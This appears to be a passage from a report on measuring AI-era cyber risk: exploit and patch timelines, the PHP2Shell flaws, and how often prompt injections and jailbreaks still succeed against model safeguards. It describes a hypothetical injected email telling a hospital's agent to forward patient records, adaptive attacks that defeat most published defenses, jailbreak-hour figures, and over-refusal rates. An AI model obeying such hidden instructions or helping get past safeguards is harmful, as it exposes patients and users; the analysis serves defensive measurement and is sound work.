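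A Halt advocate can accept every date in this history and still argue that development must stop earlier. If criminals get a capability five months after it first appears and hospitals need a year to prepare, hospitals that start preparing when the model is built won't be ready in time. On this view, the only reliable way to give them enough time is to wait before building it.

Others would restrict the release of models without stopping their development. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of the open-model hosting site Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos argues that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't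 adapt that fast.

With a buffer of five months and a preparation time of 12 months, the hospital is exposed for seven months. Diffusion advocates would try to cut the preparation time to five months, people who want to restrict release would try to stretch the buffer to 12, and Halt advocates would delay the start. The five-month figure doesn't show which remedy is best, because that depends on how much each would cost and whether it would work.

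Project Glasswing is weak evidence that restriction is futile, because the buffer ended when Z.ai chose to publish its weights. The buffer might have lasted much longer if governments had prevented publication, though Kapoor and Narayanan think that would restrict freedom too much. The case for stopping earlier has a similar weakness. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practice in controlled environments, so a halt by American companies alone might not have prevented the model from gaining this ability.

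Both arguments also assume that something bad happens when the buffer ends. Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By October 30, after a wave of serious flaws came to light, Lambert still largely held that view but was "nervous" about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

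A long buffer would weaken both camps' arguments more than a short one would. If open-weight models took five years to match Mythos Preview, Diffusion advocates would struggle to argue that restriction is futile, and Halt advocates who fear misuse would have less reason to stop development now.

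## Timing the race between exploit and patch

The adaptation buffer is the time defenders have. Whether it is enough depends on how long they need to find the flaws a new model can exploit, fix them, and install the fixes on the machines people use. Software security has the best records of these times because most of the events are dated.

### Seven dates for one flaw

The history of a serious flaw can include seven dates:

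1. Someone finds the flaw.
2. Someone writes an exploit that works.
3. Someone uses the exploit in an attack.
4. The flaw becomes public.
5. The developer releases a fix.
6. Half of the affected machines have the fix.
7. 90% of them have it.

The order of the fix, the announcement and the first attack can vary. When a friendly researcher finds a flaw, the developer usually repairs it in secret and announces the flaw and the fix on the same day. When an attacker finds it first, the first attack may come months before the announcement.

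Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a flaw's public disclosure to the first known attack that uses it, and it is negative if the attack came first. Countermeasure time runs from the first appearance of a model that can find such flaws until a stated share of machines has the fix.

Suppose such a model appears on January 1. The hospital's supplier announces a flaw and releases the fix on April 1, attackers first use the flaw on April 11, and 90% of hospitals have the fix by October 1. Time-to-exploit is ten days, counted from April 1, and countermeasure time is nine months, counted from January 1. Because the two start on different dates, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how long hospitals were exposed. The last of these hospitals to install the fix were open to attack for almost six months, from April 11 to October 1.

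### What the falling average means

The best-known series on time-to-exploit comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Mandiant counts from the patch's release, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) explains, so its figures don't fit the definition above when a developer announces a flaw before a patch is ready. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's latest estimate, and *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects the earlier ones.

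| Period | Average days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The average time to exploit was still positive in 2023, but attackers were already using most exploited flaws before a patch existed, so the average's later fall below zero was not a turning point. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on a Google forum, shows that this happened with 97 of that year's 138 exploited flaws, or 70%. Kutscher takes the latest figure to mean that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", and Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) concludes that the defenders' window has "inverted". Both descriptions already fit most of the flaws exploited in 2023.

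A negative average also doesn't mean that attackers usually exploit flaws before the patch. If they use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is −7 days, although defenders had ten days to patch nine of the ten. The median, the middle value when the flaws are sorted, would be +10. xm4ch1ne describes Mandiant's average as a median. A median of −7 would mean that attackers had used half of the flaws at least a week before the patch, which an average of −7 does not show.

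Slow attacks distort an average in the other direction. According to CPO Magazine, only two of the 2023 flaws that already had patches took attackers more than six months to exploit. Two such flaws would add at least 2.6 days to an average over 138 flaws, about half of the published average of five days. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives both the median and the mean for a similar measure, the time from a flaw's publication to its entry on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, while the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5.

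Attacks that nobody notices are a more serious problem. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that the date of the first attack is often secret, or known only to the month or quarter, so some dates are estimates. If the real first attack came before the first known one, the published figure is too high. It will fall as detection improves, even if attackers do nothing differently. The most recent figures have the opposite bias because they can't yet include flaws that attackers will first use later. For example, if attackers first use a December 2025 flaw in 2027, adding it may raise the 2025 average.

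A change in the kinds of flaws that attackers use could also lower the average. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) cites Google figures in which zero-days rose from about 62% of exploited flaws in 2020 to 70% in 2023. Even if attackers used zero-days 100 days earlier than other flaws, relative to the patch, an eight-point shift would lower the average by only eight days. The average fell by 39 days over those years, so most of the fall must have another cause.

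AI agents probably did not cause the 70-day fall since 2018–19, because 58 days of it had happened by 2023, before they were much use for hacking. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and organizational failures. The series is therefore a baseline for measuring AI's effect, and extending the old trend to 2026 implies a further fall even without better AI.

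Microsoft's figure cannot extend the series either. Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, reports a median exploitation window of less than a day, but Microsoft counts from the discovery of a flaw. Nobody can exploit a flaw before discovering it, so this figure can never be negative.

### How quickly machines get the fix

Two security companies have published years of data on repair times, and the data differ on whether repairs have become faster. Edgescan's reports, as xm4ch1ne summarizes them, put the average time to fix critical flaws in web applications at about 48 to 76 days, with no clear improvement since 2019. Healey and Jain cite Cobalt, which tests its customers' defenses by trying to break in, and whose customers' median time to resolve serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024.

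Both may be right, because a median improves when the typical repair gets faster, while an average also depends on the slowest repairs, which may be as slow as ever. The customers also differ, and companies that hire Cobalt to attack them probably care more about security than most. The news site Claw Times cites an Edgescan figure that large companies never fix 45% of the flaws in their systems. "Never" can only mean within the period Edgescan observed, but a company with that record would not fix 90% of its flaws in any useful time.

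These figures also count repairs inside particular companies, while measuring countermeasure time requires knowing the share of all affected machines that have the fix. Researchers can estimate this share for machines visible from the internet. An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to chart how many systems remained vulnerable to various flaws. For most flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell in a roughly straight line and then began to level off.

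The shape of the curve determines how much longer it takes to patch 90% of machines than half of them. Suppose half have a fix after 37 days. If the same number of machines gets the fix each day, 90% have it after 67 days. If the same fraction of the remaining machines gets it each day, 90% have it after 123 days. If the curve levels off while 20% of machines are still exposed, it never reaches 90%. A publisher who gives only the time to half therefore leaves out how long the slowest machines, such as a hospital's old ones, may stay exposed.

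### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run code on a server. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, had been in the code for years. An August audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026).

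The audit gave defenders a head start of about two months, but they lost it before the two months were up. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that one of the company's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, while they were still secret. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them. Details also leaked shortly before the planned announcement, so some of the later attempts may be evidence only of the leak.

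Other companies saw their first attempts later. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first attempt on the company's decoys to about 16 hours before the fix. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes a request that the company's firewall blocked three hours and 23 minutes before the fix.

None of these attempts is known to have worked. Amazon could not tell whether the October 17 attempt would have succeeded against a real system. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on October 22 that none had succeeded, when the internet company Cloudflare had already counted millions of attempts. Two days later, a researcher published evidence that an exploit had worked on a decoy, according to *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin,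 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls by October 28, including at least one on a network linked to the US government.

The time-to-exploit for PHP2Shell therefore depends on what counts as the first attack and on who was watching:

| First attack | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| Attempt on Amazon's decoy | −4 days |
| Attempt on OffSeq's decoy | −16 hours |
| Attempt that CrowdSec blocked | −3 hours |
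| Published evidence of success on a decoy | +3 days |
| Reported break-ins at real organizations | No more than +7 days |

Without Amazon's decoys, the first known attempt would have been dated more than three days later. Each company that adds decoys can therefore lower the figures in a series like Mandiant's. A better series would give two dates for each flaw, the first attempt and the first confirmed break-in.

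Installation was slow, though the early figures exaggerate the delay. Qualys, a security company, found that only 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations (0.13%) had the fix within 12 hours. That is too short a time to judge most organizations, which have to test a patch first. Sugue (2026), in *Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure*, reports the company's more worrying estimate that over 70% of installations may never receive a patch, because they run versions that PHP's developers no longer support.

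Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found much the same from outside, using Shodan. About three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older, for which the developers released no official fix. If owners only install official patches, fewer than half of the machines will get the fix. Owners can also move to a newer version, which is more work and may break old programs, or install the unofficial fixes that exist for some older versions.

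Version numbers are an unreliable way to count patches because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) points out that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports PHP 8.3.6, so a scanner may count it as vulnerable. sonic0002 also warns that the version number can make a vulnerable server look patched.

Defenders can also use stopgaps before they patch. CrowdSec had a firewall rule against the attack in place almost four hours before the fix came out. Qualys recommended turning off one PHP feature until a server could be updated, but warned that stopgaps do not remove the flaw. Anyone who publishes a countermeasure time should say whether it includes stopgaps, because counting them could shorten the time from months to hours for organizations that use them.

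Amazon concluded that organizations should set patching deadlines in hours, because attackers no longer wait the usual seven or 30 days. The US government gave federal agencies three days. A deadline in hours would leave the hospital little time to test patches, and it would not protect a machine that has no patch to install.

### Two readings of the same fall

Most people take the fall in time-to-exploit as evidence that attackers are winning. xm4ch1ne dates the attackers' advantage to about 2020, when Mandiant's average time-to-exploit dropped below Edgescan's average repair time. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia predicts "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, said in the same March interview that AI was finding flaws exponentially faster and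 might produce sophisticated exploits on demand within six months to a year. Both work in an industry that benefits when customers are worried, but they also know the field well.

Healey and Jain, who study cyber policy at Columbia University, read the fall from 63 days to five as good news. They suggest that "perhaps" companies now patch so quickly that attackers have to hurry. Attackers could once wait two months and still find plenty of unpatched machines, but they can't if most of those machines now get the fix within weeks.

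Cobalt's figures allow a rough check of how much of the fall this could explain. If the same fraction of the remaining machines gets the fix each day, 68% are still exposed on day 63 with a median of 112 days, compared with 31% with a median of 37 days. With the shorter median, an attacker would have to strike by day 21 to find 68% exposed.

So faster patching could explain a fall from 63 days to about 21, but not to five. If Edgescan's flat series is closer to the truth, faster patching explains none of the fall. The calculation assumes that attackers want the same share of targets as before and that Cobalt's customers are typical, and both assumptions are doubtful. Still, it suggests that Healey and Jain may have found only part of the cause.

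Healey and Jain's reading explains the negative averages less well, and those averages appeared later than the figures they discuss. Faster patching cannot hurry an attacker who strikes before a patch exists. It might push attackers toward zero-days, because known flaws lose their value too soon, and Healey and Jain note that the price of zero-days has risen. But zero-day attacks would also increase if flaws became cheaper to find.

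They could also point out that the number of exploited flaws had held fairly steady since 2017. Rapid7 has since reported that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Working faster would let attackers use a flaw sooner, but would not obviously double the number they use. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

Since both readings predict a falling average, more years of the same series will not settle the matter. Other data could:

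| Data | If faster patching is hurrying attackers | If attackers are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit for software that updates itself and for software that people patch by hand | Falls mainly where patching has sped up | Falls for both |
| Share of machines still exposed at the first attack | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Cost of a working exploit | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Share of attacks that use flaws more than a year old | Falls | Stays high |

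The first comparison is probably the best test. Attackers have the same AI models whether they target a browser or a water plant, but browsers get fixes much sooner. If time-to-exploit has fallen equally for both, patching speed cannot be the main reason. The cost of exploits is harder to interpret, because a high price on the zero-day market may reflect more buyers rather than exploits that are harder to develop. Lee's exploits for Firefox flaws, at about $1,000 each, suggest that costs had fallen by 2026 for flaws that already had a fix. Healey and Jain may therefore be partly right about the years before 2024 but a poor guide to the years since.

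### Computing the margin

The margin compares the time defenders have with the time they need:

Margin = adaptation buffer − countermeasure time

The margin is the time a capability takes to spread to attackers minus the time the fix takes to roll out, both counted from when the capability first appears. If the capability spreads in six months and the fix reaches 90% of machines in 12, the margin is minus six months. During those six months, attackers can use the capability while more than 10% of machines are still exposed.

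Suppose the 12 months consist of two months to find the flaws, three to repair them, and seven to install the repairs on 90% of machines. Suppose also that each month the same fraction of the machines still without the repairs gets them. The table changes one input at a time to show which matters most. Its last column gives the share of machines still exposed when the capability spreads.

| Change | Margin in months | Still exposed |
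|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 72% |
| Finding takes 1 month instead of 2 | −5 | 52% |
| Repair takes 1.5 months instead of 3 | −4.5 | 44% |
| Installation takes 3.5 months instead of 7 | −2.5 | 52% |
| The capability spreads in 3 months | −9 | 100% |
| The capability spreads in 12 months | 0 | 10% |
| The target is 50% of machines | −1 | 72% |
| The target is 99% of machines | −13 | 72% |

A month saved anywhere improves the margin by a month, so defenders have the most room to improve in installation, the longest of their three steps. Halving the repair time leaves fewer machines exposed on the day the capability spreads than halving the installation time does, because installation can start earlier, but faster installation soon catches up. From that day, the average machine is exposed for another 0.8 months if installation time is halved, 1.3 months if repair time is halved, and 2.2 months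 if neither changes.

Changing the target share changes the margin by 12 months, more than any other row in the table, even though the attackers and defenders stay the same. A Diffusion advocate could report a margin of −1 month and a Halt advocate −13 months from the same data. Publishers should therefore give the margin for at least two shares, along with the share still exposed when the capability spreads. For PHP2Shell, the margin for 90% of machines may have no finite value.

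Real inputs vary more than those in the table. AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag since 2025 range from four to ten months. Installing a patch can take days for a browser that updates itself and decades for a power plant. The slowest machines therefore matter most, and a few more months of buffer would do little for them. It would help more where suppliers are slow to fix their software but users install updates promptly.

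If the buffer were four months, the defenders in the example would run out of time before installing any fixes, because finding and repairing the flaws takes five months. Something similar happened to many of the open-source projects in Project Glasswing.

The calculation counts attacks from the moment a capability spreads, but attacks sometimes start earlier. Someone tried to exploit the PHP flaws before they were public, perhaps because of a leak or because a person or a model had found them independently. The margin is also defined for a single fix, while a model that searches for flaws finds thousands. To measure the margin, researchers would have to choose a fixed sample, such as the first 200 serious flaws that a new model finds, and track each one until 90% of machines have the fix.

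### Who could keep the records

Patch installation is the easier half to track, at least on the public internet. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* updates its counts every hour and records the day a scan first finds a previously vulnerable service running a fixed version. If Censys did the same for 20 widely used programs, it could publish how long it takes for 50% and 90% of vulnerable services to be patched after each new serious flaw. Researchers would need to check a sample of servers directly to correct for misleading version numbers.

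Scans run from the internet cannot reach the machines inside a hospital's network. Qualys can monitor such machines for its more than 10,000 customers, but organizations that pay for patch management probably patch faster than others. National health services could fill some of the gap by reporting how long a random sample of hospitals takes to install patches, without naming the hospitals.

Google could make its time-to-exploit series much more useful with data it probably already has. It could publish the median and the number of flaws alongside the average, separate flaws that attackers used before the patch from the rest, and count only attacks within 12 months of each patch, so that recent years are comparable with older ones. It could also recalculate each year's figure using only the sources it had in 2018, which would show how much of the fall in time-to-exploit comes from better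 detection.

With those changes, the series could show within a year or two whether attackers had become faster since capable AI agents arrived. It would not show whether attackers or defenders were gaining unless someone also published how long organizations took to install patches for the same flaws. Censys and Qualys are better placed than Google to publish those times, and a funder who could pay for only one new series should choose that one.

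## Measuring how often attacks still succeed against the best defenses

Residual attack success measures how often attacks get past the best defense available. Countermeasure time doesn't capture this because it ends once a defense is in place. A correct patch removes a flaw for good, but spam filters and the safeguards on AI models stop only some attacks.

Suppose the 300-bed hospital uses an AI agent to sort its email, and the ransomware crew sends a message with a hidden instruction that tells the agent to forward patient records. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. If the hospital's filter stops 99 of every 100 such messages, residual attack success is 1% per message. Readers cannot judge that figure unless the tester also states five things:

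- the defense, including the version of each model and filter
- what the attacker knows about the defense, from nothing to its full design
- the attacker's budget in working hours, money and computing
- the number of attempts, and whether the result counts successful attempts or broken targets
- the cost to legitimate users, such as ordinary emails that the filter blocks

If a test didn't count the legitimate messages blocked, a filter that blocked every email would get a perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a milder version of this trade-off. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app, the model's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while its rate of refusing sensitive but legitimate requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

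### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of getting past the filter and causing a leak, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99^100). An extra email costs the crew almost nothing, so 63% describes the hospital's risk better than 1% does. To keep the chance of a leak below 1% over 100 malicious emails, the filter could let through only about one in 10,000.

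Attacks may have a success rate above zero even if none succeeds in a test. If the rate were 1%, 300 trials would produce no successes about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, attackers might still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar ones.

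Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. Suppose the crew sends 100 messages to each of 100 hospitals, and 1% of all the messages work. If every hospital is equally vulnerable, about 63 of them lose records. If one hospital's agent obeys every message and the others never do, only one hospital loses records.

The attacks that worked in Anthropic's July tests were all in one scenario. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have broken about nine scenarios. VentureBeat reports that in similar tests of the older Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time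 within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts, and a message that fools one hospital's agent may fool the agents at every hospital that uses the same product. But a hospital that notices the first few messages can block the sender. Testers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single success rate.

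Comparing success rates can make a weaker attack look stronger if the attacks had different numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study of two methods for getting a model to answer harmful requests. The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries at each request while the rival had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

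Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without any special technique. At least one of 50 tries succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 techniques scored 88% with about as many tries, although the two studies judged success differently. Most of that technique's apparent success may have come from trying repeatedly.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defense

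Developers often test a defense with a list of attacks that worked on earlier models. A fixed list is easy to run and lets them repeat the test exactly. But the developers may have trained the defense on the same attacks or similar ones, and real attackers who fail with a known attack will try something else. A better test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts to it.

The clearest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defenses. Attackers' success rates against most of them had originally been reported as near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work against each defense and adapted it to that defense. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers, and checked the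 successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring system.

Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks the text that a model should trust, let through as few as 1% of attacks in a fixed test but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate detector, did better than most, but attackers still beat it 71% of the time.

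Attackers also succeeded more often when they knew how a defense worked. Against a defense called MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Their skill mattered too. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results don't show how often the crew would get past the hospital's filter. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not test how little would have been enough. They mostly tested each defense alone, whereas a hospital might use several, and they point out that detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers. But their results are a strong reason to distrust a low success rate from a fixed test, which is why Anthropic's 2026 system cards cite the paper.

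### Hidden instructions in 2026

By September 2026, the best models did very well on fixed tests of hidden instructions. The security company Gray Swan runs one with 1,804 attacks that people submitted to its competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

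Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker, Shade, which it trains on the test scenarios. In September, it ran an earlier and a stronger version of Shade against AI coding agents. Each version had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the results with and without an extra detector that looks for hidden instructions before the model acts on them.

| Attacker | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken | Fable 5.1, successful attempts | Fable 5.1, scenarios broken |
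|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier version, detector on | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger version, detector on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

A better attacker raised the success rate against an unchanged Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. Opus 5 had appeared safer than Fable 5.1 in the earlier results, but the later results reversed that ranking.

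Against the stronger attacker, the detector stopped four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The lower success rate per attempt helps the hospital if it blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages, but it only delays the leak if the crew can keep trying unnoticed.

Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because real attackers rarely know the exact system they face and risk detection each time they try. That is a good reason not to treat 91% as a forecast. But criminals can buy a popular product and practice on their own copy, so they may know more about the hospital's agent than Anthropic assumes.

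Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a filter that hands requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to stop misuse, but it exposed users to hidden instructions. Testing Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed this, so testers should evaluate the whole product that people use.

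Anthropic's browser agent did better. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts each, when the agent's strongest safeguards were on. The upper limit on the true success rate is 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, but 2.7% if each scenario counts as a single trial. The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test does not show how Fable 5.1 would do against attacks designed for it.

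### Safeguards against misuse

A jailbreak gets a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. Attackers' success rate may be close to zero until they find a universal jailbreak, and then rise close to the rate for a model with no safeguards. A single percentage describes this change poorly, so testers often report how many hours of expert work they needed to find a universal jailbreak.

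AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. For biological misuse, AISI needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is a real improvement, since a novice would probably need much longer than AISI's experts. But the comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

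More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A crew with $50,000 could easily pay for six hours of work but might struggle to hire someone as skilled.

More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes most of the variation to how much work the developer put into defense. A low attack success rate against a company's online service is weak evidence of what would happen if the company published the model's weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

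Contractors who tested Fable 5.1 had less success than AISI had with ChatGPT. Anthropic reports that one firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete, working exploit from the model alone. Another, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The testers differed, and a finished exploit is much harder to obtain than advice about hacking, so these results don't show that Fable 5.1 is 12 times as hard to jailbreak as ChatGPT.

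Even the number of successes can be disputed. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but Fable 5.1 had supplied only some of the material. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have supplied much the same. Earlier, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the previous model, Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. To avoid such disputes, the developer and the testers should agree before the test on what counts as a success, and someone other than the developer should judge the results.

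Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge correctly recognizes a share T of the real successes and wrongly counts a share F of the failures, the expected result for a true rate a is:

reported rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Suppose 0.1% of attacks succeed, and the judge counts all of them as successes, along with 1% of the failures. The reported rate would be about 1.1%, 11 times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model, because a judge may misclassify one model's answers more often than another's.

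### Contests in which the defender fights back

All of these tests use defenses that the developer set up in advance. In a real intrusion, the hospital's staff may also patch or disconnect machines while the attackers are at work. *Cybersecurity AI*, by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, tested this kind of contest in October 2025. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, all running Claude Sonnet 4.

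| Result | Share of 46 teams | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

In tests by Balassone and colleagues, AI agents succeeded almost twice as often at defense as at attack when defenders only had to patch one flaw. When defenders also had to keep their services running, the success rates were close, at 28.3% for attack and 23.9% for defense. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, which would be a serious problem for a hospital. The researchers conclude that an advantage for attackers is not inevitable.

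That conclusion is reasonable, but the matches do not establish parity. The difference between the two rates could plausibly be anything from 14 points in favor of defense to 22 points in favor of attack. Narrowing that range to about five points either way would take roughly 300 matches. The researchers also sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the time limit probably hurt attackers, who needed several steps to finish a break-in.

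The two rates also measure different tasks, and a defender can patch one flaw while an attacker uses another. Residual attack success would be the share of well-defended machines that attackers still got into. Eleven teams patched a flaw and kept everything running, and attackers got into four of their machines, or 36%. With so few machines, the true rate could be from about 15% to 65%.

The match records also give reason to doubt that a single patch helped much. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and five of the 21 whose defenders had not. Some of the break-ins may have come before the patch, and machines with obvious flaws are easier both to patch and to break into. A future contest should record the time of every patch and break-in so that researchers can tell these explanations apart.

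Many widely quoted success rates measure capability, meaning what an attacker can do when nobody defends the target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that two small models fully exploited the same vulnerable machine in 85% and 56% of runs. Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, wrote working exploits for an old version of Firefox in 98% of trials, but the test left out some of the browser's protections. AISI's simulated corporate network also has no defender who responds to the attack.

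A defender could change the results greatly. SecurityWeek mentions tests in which decoys and dead ends cut AI attackers' success by up to 91%. If decoys worked that well against the model with an 85% success rate, its rate would fall to about 8%. Capability tests are still useful as a baseline, because a 5% success rate against defenses is impressive if attackers would otherwise succeed 85% of the time, but not if they would otherwise succeed only 6% of the time.

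### The best defense and the installed one

Most organizations do not have the best available defense, so a low residual rate may describe protection that few people have. Anthropic tested a browser agent that used Claude Opus 4.5 against the same kind of attacker with three levels of protection. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so users who still had the old safeguards were hardly safer than those who had none.

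Suppose 30% of hospitals have the improved safeguards and the rest have the old ones. The average success rate is then 0.3 × 1.4% + 0.7 × 7.6%, or 5.7%. If the crew can tell which hospitals still have the old safeguards, it will attack those, and its success rate will be close to 7.6%.

Testers should report both the attack success rate against the best defense and the rate against installed defenses. If the rate against the best defense is high, money and faster installation will not be enough, and Halt advocates have a stronger case for keeping the capability from attackers. If it is low but the rate against installed defenses is high, a good defense exists but too few people use it. Diffusion advocates can then argue for helping hospitals catch up, though they would have to show that hospitals can do so before attackers get the capability.

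The best rate is easier to measure, since a tester needs only one copy of the defense. To measure the installed rate, researchers would have to survey a random sample of organizations, copy their typical setups and attack the copies. A sample of a few dozen hospitals would reveal the most common setups. The two rates probably differ widely, since the UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that many businesses neglected basic precautions.

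### Would a yearly series stay comparable?

Attackers, defenses and tests all change. In Anthropic's July figures, an attacker with 15 attempts at Gray Swan's fixed test had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 4.8% in September. The test had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the September results included requests that Opus 5's filters had redirected to an older model. The earlier version of Shade also succeeded more often against Opus 5 in September, in 2.68% of attempts, up from 0.56%, probably because of the same redirected requests.

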